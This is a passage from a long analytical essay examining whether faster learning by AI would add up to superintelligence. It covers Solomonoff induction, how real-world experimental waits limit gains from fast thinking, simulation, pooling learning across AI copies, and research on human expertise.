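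None of this refutes what Yudkowsky wrote, because a machine can list a hypothesis without any evidence for it. As he points out, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the curved geometries that Einstein needed before anyone had a use for them in physics. A machine might also look for an alternative to Newton's theory because gravity in that theory acts instantly across any distance. But a machine that lists theories without evidence will list a great many. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, and the machine halves a theory's probability for every extra bit. The odds against general relativity then start at about 10³⁰ to 1, and the apple's motion barely changes them. This calculation ignores the evidence about light in the images, but it isn't clear that an ordinary webcam would record anything about light that favours Einstein's theory.

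Having the right theory on the list would still be valuable, because the machine could use the list to choose which experiment to do. In Yudkowsky's own story, a whole civilization narrows the options to two theories after years of thought, and 128 new bits are then enough to decide between them.

### When the answer is in the data but hard to find

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes what the data imply from what a learner could feasibly work out. Its author, who has a doctorate in computer science, doubts that a superintelligence with no prior knowledge could discover gravity from three images of an apple, even if the images contained enough information. For example, a map contains enough information to find the shortest round trip through 200 cities, but there are about 10³⁷² possible routes, far too many for any computer to check.

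This example is easier than it looks, because good algorithms can rule out most of the routes without checking them individually. By 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter. Genewein and colleagues note that theoretical limits on computation often describe only the worst case, and that approximate solutions can do well with far less work. Codes illustrate the essay's point better, because an intercepted message may contain enough information to identify the key, but finding it is hopeless in practice if the cipher is well designed.

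The essay mainly argues that a learner has to build each inference on earlier ones, as a child has to learn multiplication before powers. It can skip steps only if it already has the relevant knowledge, either from earlier learning or from a design that favours the right answers. The essay concludes that nothing goes instantly from zero knowledge to superintelligence. This seems right, although the essay doesn't estimate how many steps there are and concedes that the number might be small. The need for these steps is a problem for a machine that starts with no knowledge, but an AGI that took the dispatcher's job would already have read a great deal about pipes, pressure and frost.

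### The best possible learner

When Yudkowsky says that people are far from the limit, he means Solomonoff induction, a method the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the observations. A program k bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler explanations count for more. The learner discards any program whose output contradicts the observations so far and predicts the next one by a weighted vote among the rest.

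This learner makes few mistakes. If a k-bit program is producing the observations, that program starts with at least 2⁻ᵏ of the total weight. Whenever the vote gives half or less of the remaining weight to what happens next, the learner discards at least half of that weight, so the true program's share at least doubles. Since the share can't exceed 1, this can happen at most k times. For a 1,000-bit program, the learner would make at most 1,000 mistakes of this kind, however long it watched.

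According to Genewein and colleagues, no method makes fewer prediction mistakes than Solomonoff induction on average over all computable environments. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, uses Solomonoff induction's predictions to plan its actions, and it explores when it expects the knowledge to be useful later. It would therefore move the webcam, or build a better instrument, if it had the means and a reason to.

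Defenders of the falling-apple claim point out that general relativity is short. Its equations might fit in a few thousand bits, while three images contain millions. But a program that outputs the images also has to describe the camera, the light, the apple and the planet underneath, which could take far more bits than the laws of physics. A program with cruder physics and a simpler account of the camera might be shorter overall, and the learner would then prefer it until the data ruled it out.

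People fall short of Solomonoff induction, but so will every machine, because there is no general way to determine what every program will eventually output. Checking every program of up to 1,000 bits would also be infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰¹ of them. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations to AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. We can't tell from the ideal how far below it the best learner anyone could build would fall. That learner might be far better than people at learning from a few observations, or only slightly better.

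The ideal is also poorly defined for small amounts of data. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters after billions of observations. But if the translator is 10,000 bits long, the limits on the number of surprises can differ by 10,000. Two versions of Solomonoff induction that use different languages could then draw quite different conclusions from three frames.

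Finally, Solomonoff induction is best on average over all computable worlds, but a learner adapted to one world can do better in that world. Evolution has given children expectations about faces, objects and speech, so they may need fewer examples to learn a language than an ideal learner that starts from nothing. A fair comparison would give the ideal learner the same expectations, but nobody knows how to measure the gap that would remain. When a reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* asked whether people are close to the limit on learning from data, its author replied that neither answer would be surprising.

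### What people leave unused

The argument from faster learning requires only that people waste a good deal of evidence that a feasible machine could use, even if that machine falls far short of the ideal. People do seem to waste some. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for decades without knowing that they could reveal a patient's sex. However, the network learned this from more than 280,000 patients. The result is good evidence that people overlook information in what they see, but not that a machine could discover it from a few examples.

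Prior knowledge offers a clearer way to learn from few observations. Suppose the dispatcher checks the work log and finds that crews touched only eight of the 1,024 valves that week. She can now find the shut valve with three readings instead of ten. The log supplied the other seven bits, so the rule about bits still holds. A machine that had read every log, manual and fault report from every water company would often need few new readings too. It might seem to learn from almost nothing because other people had already made most of the observations.

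The prior knowledge that makes people quick learners may not be very large. A reader of the same essay noted that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much knowledge people can inherit genetically. The author replied that the cells that turn DNA into a person also contain information. Even so, there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have an equally good head start. In the games described earlier, practice on similar tasks may already provide one.

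With prior knowledge, a dispatcher could therefore learn some things, but not all, from far fewer than 240 faults. A well-read machine would know before its first day that old iron pipes tend to burst in a freeze. It would have more trouble with facts peculiar to the city. Estimating the share of bursts that occur in iron pipes took about 99 bursts. If records from similar cities are as informative as 80 local bursts, the machine needs to see only 19 itself, but if this city's pipes are unusual, the records will mislead it. It can discover that they are unusual only by waiting for more bursts or by having someone dig up and test a few pipes.

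## How far the speed of the world limits a fast learner

Waiting for pipes to burst and digging them up take time, however clever the machine is. Pipes burst when the weather turns cold, and a crew with a digger might need a whole morning to expose one. How much this slows the machine down depends on how long the waiting is compared with the time a person would have spent thinking.

### Waiting and thinking

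Suppose a skill takes n observations, and the learner has to digest each one before it can get the next. If an observation takes time w to arrive and time c to process, learning takes

T = n(w + c).

A machine with no processing delay still has to wait, so it needs nw. If it needs the same number of observations as a person, it is faster by a factor of

n(w + c) / nw = 1 + c/w,

where c is the person's processing time.

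In the toy model in the first section, the machine learned only twice as fast as the dispatcher, because faults kept arriving while she was still thinking about earlier ones. If each two-hour wait had begun only after her four hours of thought about the last fault, each fault would have taken her six hours and the machine would have learned three times as fast. Experiments often follow this second pattern, because researchers need the last result to choose the next experiment.

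A programmer is hunting for a bug. Each test takes 10 seconds, and she needs 10 minutes to work out what the result means and what to try next. A machine running the same tests could be at most 1 + 600/10 = 61 times faster, even if it thought instantly. If the bug takes 40 tests to find, she needs almost seven hours and such a machine needs less than seven minutes.

If a medical researcher's trials run for six months and take one month to analyse, faster thinking can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17. Five trials in a row would take the researcher 35 months, and would take a machine that analysed the results instantly 30 months.

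The next table shows how much of this gain a machine gets if its thinking is faster than a person's but not instant.

| Machine's thinking speed relative to a person's | Gain on the software tests | Gain on the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.7 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 times | 57.5 | 1.17 |
| Unlimited | 61 | 1.17 |

Amdahl's law applies here too, because more processing can't shorten the waiting. In the medical researcher's case, a machine that thinks ten times faster already achieves nine-tenths of the possible time saving. Infinite speed would save another three days per trial.

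### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments on living things, which run for days, months or years, and an AI can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly does expect AI to accelerate science, perhaps significantly, but he doesn't expect instant results.

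Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence. Experiments on the weather, living organisms, economies and societies have to run in real time unless someone can simulate these things precisely enough. Building things takes time too. Even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish. If a superintelligence also had to form new concepts from raw data and check them against reality, its intelligence might grow only as fast as empirical science does.

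*Limits to Learning*, an essay on a forum for AI researchers, goes further and claims that data fundamentally limits any kind of intelligence. If observations arrive at a fixed rate, speeding up a mind is roughly like making it bigger, and both have diminishing returns. The engineers who sent people to the Moon succeeded because they had the budget to fail until they had enough data. The essay offers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. Many scientists would probably take the papers. But those papers would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as data, so this preference doesn't show that data matters more than thought.

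The history of particle physics partly supports Kelly. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, when no collider could have produced it, so thinking did yield something new. But nobody knew whether the prediction was right until 2012, when physicists at CERN found the particle with a machine that had taken more than a decade to build.

In other cases the world had supplied the observations long before anyone used them. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build hot-air balloons, but the first famous flights took place in 1783. *Limits to Learning* asks why Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase, and answers that useful ideas are very hard to find and that only testing in reality can separate the few that work from the rest. But testing a suitcase with wheels takes an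 afternoon. Here w was short and c lasted for decades, so a fast thinker would have had an enormous advantage. It's hard to say how many more inventions like this remain, because people only notice them afterwards.

### Fewer experiments, faster ones, or many at once

*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, or choose better experiments.

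Some experiments can run faster than the process they are about. To find out whether a plastic water pipe will last 50 years, engineers keep samples under pressure in hot water for about a year and extrapolate from the results. Heat speeds up the ageing, and earlier tests established how temperature affects the plastic. The method depends on that knowledge, and heat wouldn't speed up a drug trial in the same way.

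Choosing better experiments reduces n. If a person needs n₁ observations and the machine needs n₂, the machine's advantage becomes

(n₁ / n₂) × (1 + c/w).

A machine that learned as much from two trials as people learn from five would finish in 12 months instead of 35. It could never finish in less than six months, because it needs at least one trial. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, but gives no scientific example. Medicine seems to have room for improvement, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. However, many of these drugs fail because the body does something nobody had observed before, and the earlier evidence limits how many of these failures anyone could predict.

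Parallel experiments reduce the number of rounds that have to follow one another, but they don't shorten a round. Take the search for the one shut valve among 1,024 again. Suppose the valves all lie along one main, so that a pressure gauge shows whether the shut one is upstream or downstream, and a crew takes an hour to fit a gauge and read it. With m gauges in a round, the crews can divide the remaining stretch into m + 1 parts and discard all but one. The number of rounds is therefore

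log 1,024 / log(m + 1),

rounded up if necessary.

| Gauges in each round | Rounds, at an hour each | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Three crews take half as long as one. Cutting the time from five hours to two takes 31 crews, and no number of crews can finish in less than an hour.

This search suits parallel work unusually well because the company knows every useful place for a gauge before it starts. In research, people often don't know what to ask in the second round until the first is over. They can't test doses of a drug, for example, until they have discovered it. There is also only one climate and one world economy to experiment on, and building a second large collider would cost billions of dollars.

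Even so, parallel work can remove a surprising amount of waiting. *Think Twice* cites the Second World War, estimating that innovation went three or four times faster than before, but its list of wartime inventions includes radar and jet aircraft, which both existed before the war. The covid vaccines are a better example. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Developers overlapped stages that normally run in sequence, and companies started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna's main trial enrolled 30,000 people, so enough of them caught the disease within a few months to give a result. Much of the usual delay had therefore come from funding and scheduling. But designing the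 vaccine took only two days of the eleven months, and adding volunteers could not shorten the 28 days between the two doses.

Running more experiments at once also helps less if they measure the wrong thing. *Think Twice* gives high-throughput screening as an example of parallel research. In this technique, laboratory robots can test more than 100,000 chemicals a day for some effect on a protein or a cell. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though screening had become much faster. Scannell has since argued that this is partly because the quick tests are often poor predictors of what a drug will do in patients.

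### Practising in simulation

A simulation replaces the real wait with computing time. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Two people playing continuously, at an hour a game, would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million games. *Limits to Learning* warns against extrapolating from this to other domains. A simulated game of Go, like AlphaZero's simulated chess, is a real game, so the simulation can't be inaccurate.

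Simulations of physical things get details wrong. In 2019 OpenAI trained a program in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, giving it the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The engineers varied the simulated friction and cube size so that the program wouldn't depend on any one set of values. With the real hand, it still solved only about one in five of the hardest scrambles.

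Kelly argues that simulations don't escape this limit, because people have to check them against real events at the speed those events happen. This is too strong, because people can sometimes use records of past events instead. GraphCast, a weather program that DeepMind released in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and its developers could test it on the weather of past years without waiting ten days for each result. But it had learned from weather data that took 39 years to collect.

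Something similar happened with proteins. As an example of thinkism, The Technium quotes a scenario in which an AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold can now accurately predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. A fast learner can therefore get a lot from the world's many existing records. It runs into trouble when there are no records of what it needs to know, such as how the human body responds to a molecule that nobody has made before.

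Simulation still helps in such cases if it reduces the number of real trials. If it could replace four of the medical researcher's five trials, the machine would need six months plus computing time, instead of 30 months. The last trial would still have to run in real time to test whether the simulation was right.

### Does a superintelligence need to know the answer already?

Steven Byrnes answers the objection about data differently. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that superintelligence is about being able to figure out things you don't know, not about already knowing them. He imagines a million sped-up copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's. If asked about cryptocurrency, they might not know the answer, because their training might have included nothing about it. They would then spend a day on it, which for them would be months or years. They would read up on the subject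 and everything it depends on, play with the code, and end up understanding it better than any human expert.

A shortage of data would not necessarily keep a machine from being superintelligent, because people have to wait for the same data. A machine that understood every trial better than the best doctors do, and designed better trials, would be a better medical scientist than they are, even while all of them were waiting for the next result.

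But cryptocurrency is a favourable example, because the code is public and runs on a computer, so w is close to zero. If you asked the same million copies whether an untested drug prevents dementia, after a day they might have an excellent plan for a trial, but they wouldn't have the answer. Byrnes accepts that a machine can't know what it has had no way of finding out. He has also described an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once, day and night. That would greatly reduce the number of rounds, but someone would first have to build and supply the laboratories.

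Byrnes describes superintelligence as figuring things out "much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains". In drug trials, such a machine could be better than humans soon after it appeared. But it would be much faster only if it needed far fewer rounds of trials than people do, because thinking faster would speed up the process by a factor of 1.17 at most.

He also expects that training an AGI from nothing to the level of an adult would take perhaps a couple of weeks, whereas people need decades. He thinks developers would rather spend a few months making the training faster than run it for a year. This assumes that they can supply the experience faster than real time. They can with text, recordings and simulations, but a single robot that had to learn from its own mistakes would have to wait for objects to fall and people to answer its questions.

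### Which kinds of work involve the most waiting

The factor 1 + c/w gives a rough way to sort kinds of work. The times in this table are only plausible guesses, except for the two cases worked out earlier.

| Work | Wait for each result | Human thinking time | Largest gain from faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with software that checks each step | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 361 times |
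| Fixing a program that has automatic tests | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 61 times |
| Trying a change in how a neural network is trained | 2 days | 1 day | 1.5 times |
| Growing cells in a dish | 1 week | 2 days | 1.3 times |
| Testing a drug on patients | 6 months | 1 month | 1.17 times |
| Ageing a plastic pipe in hot water | 1 year | 1 month | 1.08 times |

So the premise that informative perceptions arrive fast enough is true for the work at the top of the table, but mostly false for the work at the bottom unless the machine can get by with fewer rounds. AI research falls in between, because testing a new idea about training often requires a training run.

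Recent achievements of AI systems fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a programming tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI. Many of the manuscripts have proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In both kinds of work, a machine can make a mistake, detect it and try again many times an hour.

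Research in biology has been slower, even when an AI quickly found the right hypothesis. In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion matched an explanation that his team had reached but not yet published, though the system had access to one of the team's earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. According to the BBC, the work had taken the team about a decade, including several years to prove that the explanation was right. Starting with the hypothesis would have saved them years, but they would still have had to do the experiments.

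The development of the drug rentosertib shows in more detail where the time goes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company had a candidate drug by early 2021, about 18 months after the project began. The first trial to compare the drug with a placebo in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years later. In it, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest daily dose could breathe out slightly more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out slightly less. The groups were small, so the drug still needs a larger trial.

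If the AI had designed the drug instantly, the whole process up to publication would have been only about 1.35 times faster. But the patients took the drug for only 12 of the more than 200 weeks that followed the design stage. The remaining weeks were spent making the drug, testing its safety in animals and healthy volunteers, getting approvals, finding patients, and analysing and publishing the results. A machine could do some of this work and help people run other parts at the same time, as the vaccine developers did. But it couldn't shorten the 12 weeks of treatment without changing what the trial measured.

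## Whether faster learning adds up to superintelligence

The fifth premise is that learning faster adds up to superintelligence. This could be false even if the waits are short, the machine keeps what it learns, and it learns more each day than a person. The machine could level off as a very good professional, or know a great many jobs without being outstanding at any of them. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what kind of superintelligence one has in mind.

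Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. If a large water main burst, a speed superintelligence might work out in a second a plan that would take the best dispatcher a day. A collective superintelligence might give each of a thousand dispatchers a piece of the network and combine their answers. A quality superintelligence might notice something about the network that no dispatcher would have noticed, however long they had.

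Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, since a fast enough mind could do the research needed to design a better one. That may be right, but it depends on redesigning AI systems, and the argument from faster learning is supposed to work without that.

### A thousand years of study

A mind running a million times faster than a person's would get through a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. Given a thousand years to study, a scholar of ordinary professional talent who never aged or lost interest could master a hundred fields at ten years each, far more than anyone ever has. Her brain probably wouldn't fill up, since a thousand years of learning at Zheng and Meister's rate would use less than a thousandth of its maximum capacity.

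It's less clear that she would be far ahead of the best people in each field. A thousand years of work is only what a thousand researchers do in one year. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires much more. If its "tens of thousands" of experts means 20,000, they do 200,000 years of work in ten years, and the machine has to beat that in about one. A machine no better than one of those experts would have to run 200,000 times faster, or as 2,000 copies that each ran 100 times faster. A single mind might need less speed because it wouldn't have to explain things to colleagues, or more because it wouldn't have the experts' many different ways of looking at a problem.

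In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Presumably it would not. Vinge used the example to distinguish "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which requires more than speed. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

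The dog fails because it can't learn to read maps. The scholar can learn anything that people have learned, and so can an AGI, by definition. Vinge's example therefore doesn't show that a fast AGI would fail to overtake the best people. But there may be ideas that people can't learn, just as dogs can't learn to read maps. If so, an AGI with only a human range of abilities couldn't learn them either, and learning faster would never make it a quality superintelligence.

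### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there are no ideas that only a more advanced mind could understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. He relies on the fact that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run every program that any other computer can run. If thinking is a kind of computation, then a person could in principle have any thought that a more advanced mind could have. Only speed and memory would limit them, and people can add to both with pencils, paper and computers. On this view, dogs are below a threshold, all people are above it, and there is no higher threshold.

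The fact about computers is well established, but it may not carry over to understanding. Suppose a clerk carries out a chess program by hand, taking a minute over each position. A computer that examines 50 million positions a second does in one second what would take the clerk 95 years. The clerk would eventually produce a superb move, perhaps with no idea why it was good. Deutsch could reply that following steps is not the same as explaining them, and that the clerk could then find out why the move worked.

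Some explanations might be too big for one person to grasp. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they typically use about three causes and six steps. A modern airliner is too complicated for one person to comprehend. Engineers manage by dividing it into parts that somebody understands, which works as long as the parts don't affect each other too much. If everything in a problem affected everything else, people might be able to check each step of a solution that none of them could have found. Even if the only obstacle were limited memory, it would be hard to distinguish from a difference in the quality of thinking.

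Some people conclude that the word "superintelligence" is a mistake. They argue that speed, memory and copying are better equipment, and that a machine with them would still think the way people do, just as a dispatcher with a live map and a radio doesn't have a higher kind of mind than one with a telephone. They add that if a machine's answers made no sense to any person, even after patient explanation, we would have no reason to call them intelligent.

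Yudkowsky argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) that someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A good teacher could probably have explained it in an afternoon, which supports the equipment view. But it took people about three more centuries to build a machine that cooled things this way. Understanding an idea once someone explains it is very different from coming up with it.

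An answer can also be right without being explainable. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to settle a question about whole numbers with a 200-terabyte proof. Each step is simple and other programs can check the proof, but a person would need more than 200,000 years to read it all.

The equipment objection therefore counts only against quality superintelligence. People who raise it accept that a machine could be much faster than people, remember far more and run as many copies of itself. A machine that used these advantages to outperform the best people in nearly every field would be a superintelligence by the usual definition, which depends only on performance.

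There is also some evidence that intelligence depends on more than equipment. Sotala reports an argument by Yudkowsky that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly. If size were all that mattered, apes would probably have become as intelligent as people much sooner, which suggests that the brain's design had to improve as well. Deutsch could say that this improvement was the step to universality, and that it can only happen once. Nobody seems to have found a way to test this.

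### How copies could pool what they learn

Pooled learning avoids this dispute because its goal is a collective superintelligence. In one possible version, engineers make a thousand copies of one AGI and give each a different job, such as dispatching repair crews, running a payroll or designing pumps. The copies all learn for two years, no faster than a person would. They then send back what they have learned as case records, notes or changes to their weights. The engineers combine all this in one system and install it in all thousand jobs, so the dispatcher now also knows how to design a pump. Then the cycle starts again.

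A person who needed two years to learn each job could learn 20 in a 40-year career. The combined system can do a thousand jobs after two years, although no copy learned faster than a person. So this route to superintelligence doesn't require faster processing or better sample efficiency. Patel relied on it in his 2025 essay when he wrote that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become a superintelligence "without any further algorithmic progress". He means progress after someone has solved continual learning, so his version still needs at least one invention.

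Patel's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of jobs alone, since the best person in each job would still beat a system with only two years' experience of it. The system could improve by pooling the experience of many copies in the same job. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. Researchers have since found similar curves for many skills. The table compares the pooled system with a human dispatcher who has 40 years' experience, assuming that dispatchers' errors follow the same curve. The last column also assumes that a quarter of the human's errors come from things no dispatcher could have known.

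| Pooled experience | Errors compared with the veteran's, if experience can remove them all | Errors compared with the veteran's, if a quarter are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 100% | 100% |
| 400 years | 48% | 61% |
| 4,000 years | 23% | 42% |
| 40,000 years | 11% | 33% |

A hundred copies would accumulate 400 years of experience in four years, and ten thousand copies would accumulate 40,000. With the same learning algorithm throughout, the system could make a ninth as many errors as the veteran. If a quarter of the veteran's errors are unavoidable, the system would make a third as many, and further experience could never reduce that below a quarter. Whether that counts as greatly exceeding the best human is debatable.

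The system could also combine what it has learned in different jobs. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested treating the disease with fish oil, which apparently nobody had proposed before. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped with one form of the disease. A system that knew a thousand jobs could look for connections like this between 499,500 pairs of jobs.

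However, a system can know two facts without connecting them. In 2023 Patel asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, why language models that had memorized so much of human knowledge hadn't made a discovery by putting pieces of it together. Models have since produced new results, particularly in mathematics, so the question has lost some of its force. But the earlier lack of discoveries suggests that breadth alone isn't enough.

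Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for more efficient software as well as more and better chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, there would be enough to run about ten billion copies of an AI system for every one that can run today, which is more than the world's population. They think it would be hard to deny that billions of fast human-level instances amounted to a superintelligence. That seems right if the copies work together well, which isn't guaranteed.

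### What pooling loses

Merging the weights is the obvious way to combine what the copies have learned, but it can destroy a lot of it. Say that all the copies start with weights w and that copy i changes them by Δᵢ. Averaging the weights of k copies gives

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k,

so with a thousand copies, only a thousandth of each change survives. Adding the changes without dividing by k preserves them in full, but they interfere with each other. Nobody trained the payroll copy to leave the urgency of burst pipes alone. If each of the other 999 copies happens to shift the urgency score of a burst by 0.01 up or down at random, the shifts typically add up to about 0.3. That is half the size of the error that training corrected in the earlier example of the hospital pipe.

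In 2024, Enneng Yang and colleagues measured this loss with eight copies of an image-recognition model, each trained on a different task, such as reading traffic signs or identifying cars.

| System | Average score on the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 48% |
| Eight specialists, each on its own task | 90% |
| One model with the specialists' average weights | 66% |
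| One model from the researchers' best merging method | 81% |
| One model trained on the data for all eight tasks | 89% |

Pooling the experience worked almost perfectly, while merging the weights lost between a fifth and more than half of the specialists' gains. This suggests that copies should send their records to a central training run instead of merging their weights. But that run would have to process everything that thousands of copies had seen, and the water company might not want its customers' phone calls used for training.

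Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose k copies each estimate how long an old main will last, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent estimates, and a billion are worth 5. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two copies of one model would presumably agree more often still. Working in different cities would make the copies' errors less similar, but every merger would put them all back on the same weights.

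The difficulty of working together can also limit what a group achieves. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, though they discussed their moves in an online forum and had four strong young players advising them. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking badly because speech conveys so little of what is in one brain to another. Copies of an AI that could exchange their internal states might do much better.

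More bandwidth between copies wouldn't help if the task is hard to divide. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams. On a financial task that divided neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 80% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A billion copies might therefore be superintelligent at searching for new drugs but no better than one copy at following a long chain of reasoning.

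Finally, running the copies costs money. Suppose one human-level copy costs $10 an hour in computing. Doing the 200,000 years of expert work in one year would then cost about $17.5 billion. But Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, which would cut this to about $17 million after five years. They also warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power per copy. Cost is therefore more likely to delay a collective superintelligence than to prevent one.

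### How much room there is above the experts

How far pooling or faster learning could take a machine depends on how many of the experts' errors are avoidable. Sotala approaches this through research on human expertise, which suggests that experts mostly rely on learned patterns to see what matters and what to do, rather than weighing up options. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but water had little effect, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He had noticed that the fire didn't match the pattern he had learned from other kitchen fires, though at first he put his decision down to extrasensory perception.

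People only learn such patterns if they find out whether they were right. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and others whose experts perform badly, including clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon sees the result, while an intelligence analyst faces a new kind of problem each time and may never learn the answer. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later agreed that good intuition requires a field with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback. A machine would have little to learn from a thousand years of predictions that nobody scored.

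Machines might come to greatly exceed people even in fields that are not like weather forecasting today, because fields can change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala also discusses a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. Scores ranged from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident and completely wrong ones, and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.5.

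| Forecasters | Score | The same score as always giving this probability to what then happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| The best participants, or superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they predicted events 300 days away better than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Teams that shared information also did better than individuals with similar training. People had been leaving a lot of usable evidence unused in political forecasting, a field that had seemed to have no real experts. There must be a limit to this accuracy, since it falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

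Sotala also asks whether more intelligence continues to bring benefits. A long-running American study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people, and Sotala compares participants from the top 1% in ability. In the highest quarter of this group, 32% earned doctorates and 3% got tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 20% and 0.4% in the lowest quarter. So the benefits of ability don't seem to run out within the human range. Sotala thinks human intelligence is limited by things like the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy, and sees no reason why learning should stop improving at the same point.

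This is plausible, but careers are an awkward measure of ability. When hundreds of people compete for one post, a slightly better candidate gets it and the rest get nothing, so a sevenfold difference in tenure may reflect a small difference in ability. The figures also can't show what happens above the human range.

Sotala gives a more direct reason to expect faster learning. Strong chess players improve by going through a grandmaster's games, guessing each move before they look at it and working out what they missed when they are wrong. This is tiring, so people can only do it for a limited time. A machine could do it with everything it perceived, and so might learn more from each observation. It could also practise on recordings of people talking, without waiting for conversations of its own.

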